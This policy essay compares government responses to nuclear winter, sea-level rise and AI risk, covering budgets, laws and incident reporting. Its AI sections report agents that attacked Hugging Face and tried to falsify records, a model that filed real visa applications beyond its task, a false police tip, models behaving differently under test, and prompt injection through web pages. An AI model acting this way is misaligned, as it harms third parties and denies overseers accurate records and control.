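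In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from the smaller war between India and Pakistan, as well as the effect of the soot on the climate. They worked at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot 9 to 13 kilometres up, the simulated world cooled about as much as in earlier studies, so the two sides largely agree about what soot that high would do to the climate. But their own simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, nearly all of which stayed below 12 kilometres, and none of their simulations led to a nuclear winter.

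Toon and two other critics said the fire simulations used too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered that it had tested more fuel and that its wind was too weak to prevent a firestorm. It agreed that the question about cloud needed more work.

That objection looks the most serious. In later simulations, moist plumes rose much higher than dry ones, and a relative humidity of about 50% was enough to carry soot into the stratosphere. But moisture also produces rain, and the National Academies' review calls the removal of soot by rain a major unknown.

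A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. According to Scouras and colleagues, Livermore found a larger climate effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the university researchers expected.

Wildfires provide some real-world evidence for the second step of the theory. Sunlight heated the smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, causing it to rise into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table, and forests burn differently from cities.

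The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much cooling any of its scenarios would cause. It found that the uncertainty is especially large for fires and smoke, and for how societies would react. Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests. The committee wants federal agencies to have several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, which would show where the models disagree. Controlled burns and surveys of buildings could also narrow the range of estimates.

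### Why the owners of the weapons study the blast

American officials have known about the theory of nuclear winter for decades. In a 1984 briefing published by the National Security Archive (2022), the Defense Nuclear Agency warned of "atmospheric trauma". Several agencies predicted severe disruption to food supplies in a 1988 study. According to GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, an audit summary, the Pentagon had found the theory plausible and thought that analyses of nuclear war should take it into account.

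Yet *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's assessments have covered only immediate military effects, such as blast and local fallout. Foundations and campaign groups have provided most of the recent money for nuclear winter research, while the Pentagon wants $71.4 billion for its nuclear forces.

An official can support both choices without contradiction. Deterrence is meant to prevent the war, and if it works, nobody needs plans for the famine. But nobody can be sure that it will always work. Suppose a war like the one in the bottom row of the table has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and food planning would save 1% of those who would otherwise starve:

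- expected lives saved worldwide: 5.3 billion × 0.01 × 0.001 = 53,000 a year
- American share, at 4.25% of the world's population: about 2,250
- value at $14.2 million a life: $32 billion a year

Even if the soot estimates have only a one in ten chance of being right, the planning is worth $3.2 billion a year. The 1% is a guess, but a government could improve on it fairly cheaply.

Publicising the danger of nuclear winter is harder for countries that own nuclear weapons. If the United States announced that using its missiles could starve Americans, a rival might conclude that the US would never fire them. Scouras and colleagues call this being "self-deterred". They also describe the opposite argument, that fear of nuclear winter should make everyone less willing to attack. A government that believed this would have good reason to publicise the danger, but the United States doesn't do so.

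The research also gave governments a reason to shrink their arsenals. Sagan wanted the world to cut its stockpiles below the level at which a nuclear winter might begin, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Officials who thought such cuts were dangerous had a motive to emphasize the uncertainties in the research.

Ross goes further and argues that scientists' findings have followed their employers' interests, with the weapons laboratories playing down the climate effects. The record is more mixed. An internal Livermore study in 1983 projected that land would cool by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by Portside (2024). The agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for the National Academies review, and some of the university scientists openly campaign for disarmament. Institutional interests better explain why research is missing than what the existing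 research found.

In December 2024, other countries tried to fill the gap through a UN General Assembly resolution, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), which set up an independent panel to study the effects of nuclear war. It passed by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States has no recorded vote but had abstained earlier in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will writes in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* that Britain and France reportedly lobbied their NATO allies to vote no.

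In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's ambassador, Riley, said that a UN panel on the effects of nuclear war could not produce "new" evidence, that its aims were vague and that money was short. The claim about evidence looks weak, because the National Academies' committee published a long list of open questions seven months later. Riley's point that everyone already knows a nuclear war would be horrific seems stronger. A better forecast might not change anyone's wish to avoid one, but it would help a country that imports its food decide how much to store. The panel's 21 experts will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

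Companies and defence ministries that value AI could have a similar reason not to examine its side effects, because the findings might strengthen the case for delay. Outsiders would also find these side effects harder to investigate. University scientists could study nuclear winter with ordinary climate models, but nobody can test an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission. Investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face required records of what OpenAI's agents had done. A government that wants to know about these risks therefore has to secure access to models and records for people who don't depend on the technology's success.

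### How far the sea might rise

The sea has risen about 20 centimetres since 1901. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, projected how much further it would rise by 2100, compared with the average for 1995–2014:

- very low emissions: 0.28 to 0.55 metres
- very high emissions: 0.63 to 1.01 metres

The IPCC calls these ranges "likely", which means at least a 66% chance, so the true figure could well fall outside them. It could not rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 or 5 metres by 2150 if emissions are very high.

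Most of that upper tail comes from Antarctica. Tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight and expose still taller ones behind them, but scientists disagree about whether this would happen quickly. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues found that the Thwaites glacier was less vulnerable to such a collapse this century than some had feared. Engineers designing a sea wall can therefore predict sea level fairly well for the next few decades but poorly for 2120.

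### A fund in law and money after floods

A flood in 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, and the country spent decades building barriers and dams. The current Delta Programme started without another disaster prompting it. A government committee recommended it in 2008, and a law that took effect in 2012 gave it a commissioner and a fund.

The Delta Commissioner proposes a plan every year, and the Dutch government presents it to parliament alongside the budget. The government plans the Delta Fund's spending more than a decade ahead, so a dike project doesn't have to compete with each year's emergencies. It has until 2050 to ensure that nobody living behind the dikes faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood.

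The commissioner can only advise. In 2021, the commissioner warned that the country was planning many new homes in low-lying places, but ministers and councils remained free to approve them. The Netherlands is also an easy case because about a quarter of it lies below sea level and the Dutch receive nearly all the benefit of their own dikes, so they can't wait for another country to pay.

In the United States, where voters reward relief more than prevention, much of the money for flood protection comes after a flood. The federal government spent about $14.5 billion on New Orleans's defences after Hurricane Katrina broke through the old ones. FEMA's largest mitigation programme, which pays for work such as raising houses, normally starts only once the president has declared a disaster, and its funding depends on how much aid that disaster requires.

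In 2018, Congress created a partial exception, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which pays for protection before a disaster. BRIC is still funded by setting aside up to 6% of estimated spending on disaster aid, so a run of bad years increases its budget.

In April 2025, FEMA cancelled BRIC, calling it wasteful and political, and dropped grant applications going back to 2020. Twenty states sued in July. In August, a federal judge in Boston, Richard Stearns, stopped the government from spending about $4 billion of BRIC money on other things. In December, he ruled the cancellation unlawful because Congress had provided the money for this purpose, and ordered FEMA to reverse it.

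The states could enforce the law in court, which they could not have done with a president's promise. But towns had lost eight months by then, and it is easier for a judge to restore a programme than to make officials run it quickly.

### What a dollar of mitigation saves

The best-known American estimate is that federal mitigation grants save $6 for every dollar spent. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit organisation that Congress established, published it in 2019. Its researchers sampled projects from 23 years of grants and modelled the losses from future disasters with and without each project. They counted repairs, lost business, temporary housing, injuries and deaths. The savings per dollar were $7 for river floods, $5 for wind, and $3 each for earthquakes and wildfires.

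The result depends on how much future savings count. The institute discounted them at about 2.2% a year. If the savings arrive evenly over 75 years, a project that returns $6 at that rate returns about $4.90 at 3% and $2.30 at 7%. The project still pays for itself at 7%, but the lower return would matter to a finance ministry choosing between projects.

FEMA also generally funds projects only if their expected benefits exceed their costs, so the average is a poor guide to the projects it rejects. The sample included too few storm-surge projects to calculate a figure for them, so the $6 figure is weak evidence about sea walls. The US Chamber of Commerce and the insurer Allstate later put the figure at $13, largely because they also counted the wider damage to local economies.

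### Deciding in advance when to act

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected London from storm surges since 1982. The rising sea will eventually make it inadequate. Replacing it now could waste billions of pounds if the sea rises slowly, but a replacement takes decades to plan and build, so waiting for certainty could leave the city exposed.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, uses adaptive pathways to deal with this. Planners list possible measures, from raising the walls to building a new barrier downstream, and work out how much sea-level rise each can handle. They monitor ten indicators, including the sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences. If the sea rises faster than expected, they bring decisions forward or switch to a stronger measure.

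The sea level at which they must decide can be written as:

decision level = highest level the old defence can handle − (speed of rise × time needed to replace it)

Suppose an old defence can handle a rise of 80 centimetres and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build.

| Speed of rise | Rise while the new defence is built | Level at which to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 millimetres a year | 12 centimetres | 68 centimetres |
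| 8 millimetres a year | 24 centimetres | 56 centimetres |
| 16 millimetres a year | 48 centimetres | 32 centimetres |

The planners don't have to agree on the sea level in 2100, but they need to notice when the rise speeds up, because a faster rise lowers the decision level while the sea is climbing towards it.

The agency checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. In the first full review, in 2023, it moved the date for raising the walls in central London from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the Barrier by 2070.

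A badly chosen indicator could still set off a false alarm. The agency closed the Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in a normal year, but 41 of those closures were because of swollen rivers rather than high tides alone. The plan also doesn't oblige any future government to pay for a new barrier, and London has no equivalent of the Delta Fund.

Governments could use the same method for AI without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. They might decide now, for instance, that once a model can break into a well-defended network without help, its developer must meet stricter security rules before training a stronger one. People who think the danger is remote could accept such a rule because they would not expect it to take effect for years.

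The main difficulty is how fast AI advances. AI models first succeeded on one of the AI Security Institute's easier test networks only eight months before they succeeded on its hardest. A government that started work at the first success, and needed three years to pass a law and train inspectors, would be ready 28 months after the second. A review every five years would be far too slow to correct the threshold. Measurements of AI are also less dependable than tide-gauge readings, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

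Officials can't do much about how fast rival companies and countries improve their models, but they can shorten their response time. In the formula, halving the time needed to act helps as much as halving the speed of the rise. A government that had already passed the law and trained the inspectors could set its threshold much closer to the dangerous level and still act in time.

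## What governments have committed to AI risk

A government can respond quickly to a dangerous AI system only if it already has inspectors, money and legal powers. By December 2026, several governments had some of these. Britain had a well-funded testing office that could not order a company to do anything. The European Union and two American states had passed binding laws by the end of 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The US federal government had forced a company to withdraw two models, but the federal testing unit had no permanent head.

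Governments now do fairly well on AI misuse by the three marks of priority (an office, a standing budget, and a binding deadline or power). Loss of control is still a low priority in Washington and, to a lesser extent, in London.

### The testing offices in London and Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release and publishes some of the results. It is a research organisation within the science department, not a regulator, so it can warn about a model but can't stop a company from releasing it.

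On 30 November 2026, the institute posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), from its two directors. The same day, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Ministers very likely needed officials with experience testing models to get that assessment.

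Studying loss of control is different from being responsible for managing it. When Parliament asked a minister about coordination between departments, the minister did not name anyone in charge.

The American unit, CAISI, is less stable. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the unit got a new director in April but lost them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The unit has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

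In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money. Both could happen. Officials can still use unpublished test results to make decisions, but legislators can't check whether officials ignored those results.

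### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a task force on AI on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
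- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

The four officials who lead the task force report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members are therefore far more senior than CAISI's, but the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can't fine companies, although Ferguson's commission can already take them to court.

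The task force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The task force had not reported by early December. Officials missed the president's 240-day deadline for a National Risk Register, which is a poor precedent.

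At the first meeting, members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The first two largely concern attackers, and the third could cover loss of control. Members did not discuss new laws or rules. Trump's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), lists ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" as the first aim and protecting Americans' interests as the second.

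The task force is also meant to carry out an accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says that six developers back it and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. American stockbrokers have a body like that, but a federal regulator supervises it and must approve its rules. Nobody has yet said who would supervise one for AI.

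### What governments spend

The table compares spending on AI risk with spending on other threats. Dollar values for British sums use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million = $161 million).

| Item | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| US defence | $1.45 trillion | The full request for 2027, not yet law |
| US air and missile defence | $35.6 billion | The Senate's draft bill for 2027, mostly interceptors |
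| US grants to states for health emergencies | $735 million | The main federal grant in 2023, for all health emergencies |
| US planetary defence | $304 million | NASA's request for 2026, mostly one telescope |
| CAISI, current | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026, for testing AI systems and related work |
| CAISI, planned | $28 million | A proposed increase, with nothing specifically for loss of control |
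| UK AI Security Institute, current | About $80 million a year | Testing and research on misuse and loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra | £120 million ($161 million) | Announced in October 2026, with no period given |
| UK AI biosecurity | £165 million ($221 million) | A new laboratory, disease surveillance and medicines |
| UK AI cyber defence | £130 million ($174 million) | Two programmes to find weaknesses and block attacks |

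ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute's current budget is about $80 million. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends more than 60 times as much on its testing office relative to national income. That ratio overstates the difference in effort because it leaves out other American work, such as the National Security Agency's centre for AI security, whose budget is secret.

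The House bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the unit needed. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

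The extra £120 million for the British institute would raise its budget by about half if it covers four years, or triple it if it covers one, after which the budget may fall back. The other new safety programmes in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) come to £295 million. About 71% of the combined money is therefore for biosecurity and cyber defence, and the rest goes to the institute, which studies loss of control alongside other risks.

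OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory free use of their models worth up to £200 million, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. The government tests both companies' models for safety, and ministers may be slower to regulate firms that their scientists depend on.

### What a government can make a developer do

The US government took its most forceful action so far in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The models returned on 1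 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

So the US government can act within days when it wants to, without waiting years for a new law. But nobody outside the government and the companies knows what a model has to do to pass. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models in August without releasing it, and The Information found that it was still refusing to release details in November. Secrecy has an advantage, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, though it also stops outsiders from finding out whether the tests cover loss of control.

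A check 30 days before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers developers' own use of their models as well as public release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *The Paypers*, a trade publication. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

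The EU's AI Act has the heaviest penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The dates are staggered:

- 2 August 2025: the duties began for new models.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.
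- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of the same company's revenue, so a large developer that cared only about money might rather pay the fine than delay a model by a day.

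Members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | The mildest of the three | No binding federal safety standards |
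| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Does not yet have the force of law |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |

In June, Trahan and Obernolte were leading a draft framework that would have overridden many state AI laws, so the debate has changed. But 18 months is a long time for this subject. AI models advanced from the AI Security Institute's easier test networks to its hardest in less than half that time.

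### Rules about attackers and rules about control

A developer can comply with a rule about misuse by refusing dangerous requests, screening customers and guarding its model against theft. These measures might not stop a model that acts without being asked.

| Measure | Covers misuse or foreign rivals | Covers loss of control | Binds developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes | Not designed for it | Yes |
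| US access before release | Terms not public | Terms not public | Voluntary on paper |
| US incident guidance, October 2026 | Only where the two overlap | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK biosecurity and cyber programmes | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | No |

The October guidance, which NSA (2026) announced jointly with CAISI and other agencies, is the clearest federal statement on loss of control so far. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page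 for the agent to read. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-proof logs and to find the cause before restarting a system.

Hoefer gives an example from Anthropic, which asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this, and the department processed none of the applications.

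California's binding definition is narrower than the voluntary federal one. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That clause might have applied to the July agents, since some of them tried to falsify records, but a company's lawyers could dispute that. A legislature could easily fix this by copying the federal wording into law.

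Short reporting deadlines also do little if developers are slow to notice incidents. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A 72-hour limit that runs from detection would have shortened that delay only slightly. Hoefer adds that a frank report helps someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident, so companies may write as little as they can.

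Governments differ in how they treat the risk of losing control of AI. The EU and California legally require developers to address it. Britain has an expert office and a budget to deal with it, but no powers over developers for this purpose and no named coordinator. The US federal government has issued voluntary guidance, and the president's science advisers have yet to write a report, one-third of which is to cover loss of control.

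### Declarations between governments

In July 2026, Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called for global rules to prevent an "AI Hiroshima", according to the OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*. But the national risk register her government published that month left AI off its main matrix.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries two weeks later to agree within a year on a global framework with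 independent oversight.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to reach an agreement that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Almost any government could sign up to that principle, so a useful agreement would also have to specify which behaviour counts as losing control, who checks for it, and what a country must do when its own company's model fails. The federal definition of a control incident could supply the first of these, and it comes from the country that has been most reluctant to accept international rules.

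### What moved governments

Governments did more about AI in the second half of 2026 than in most earlier years, and the order of events may help explain why.

| When | What happened | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability | US executive order and withdrawal of two models in June |
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Members of Congress demanded action in August |
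| September | A researcher quit Anthropic over extinction risk, and company heads called for a slowdown | The White House accord, then the task force |
| October | Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents | The task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents |
| November | AI helped in a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry | Burnham called for a G20 agreement |

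On one reading, officials responded to evidence. A jump in hacking ability can explain the June measures, which came before both the attack on Hugging Face and the September resignation. Britain put much of its new money into cyber defence and biosecurity, where tests can show what models can do. The agencies published the October guidance within days of the task force's demand for disclosure, so they had probably been writing it for months and were not just reacting to headlines.

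The other reading is that officials reacted to public alarm, and that their interest may fade with it. Trump's change of position supports this. On 14 September, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Investigators had published their account of the Hugging Face attack the month before, so the main evidence was already available. The task force followed 20 days later. In those 20 days, the heads of leading companies had asked for a slowdown and the resignation had drawn huge attention. The midterm elections were by then about a month away. The measures that the alarm produced in Washington were also easy to abandon: a task force with a 120-day assignment, an accord that no court can enforce, and voluntary guidance.

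Lobbying probably explains the form of these measures better than their timing. Companies that expect oversight would usually rather regulate themselves, and the accord lets them. But they don't always lobby for less government. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Most of the binding laws predate the 2026 alarm over AI. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the governors of California and New York signed their laws in 2025. Legislators had worked on these laws for months or years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Of the laws described here, only Illinois's dates from 2026. It is not yet clear whether the year's events will lead Congress to pass any of the three federal proposals before it.

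Public alarm can also produce lasting institutions. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when public worry was high. The British institute has since kept its staff and increased its budget under three prime ministers. The American one has changed its name twice, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing. Both countries saw the same models and incidents, so neither the evidence nor the alarm can explain much of the difference. Britain gave its institute about eight times as much money, and successive governments stayed interested in its findings.
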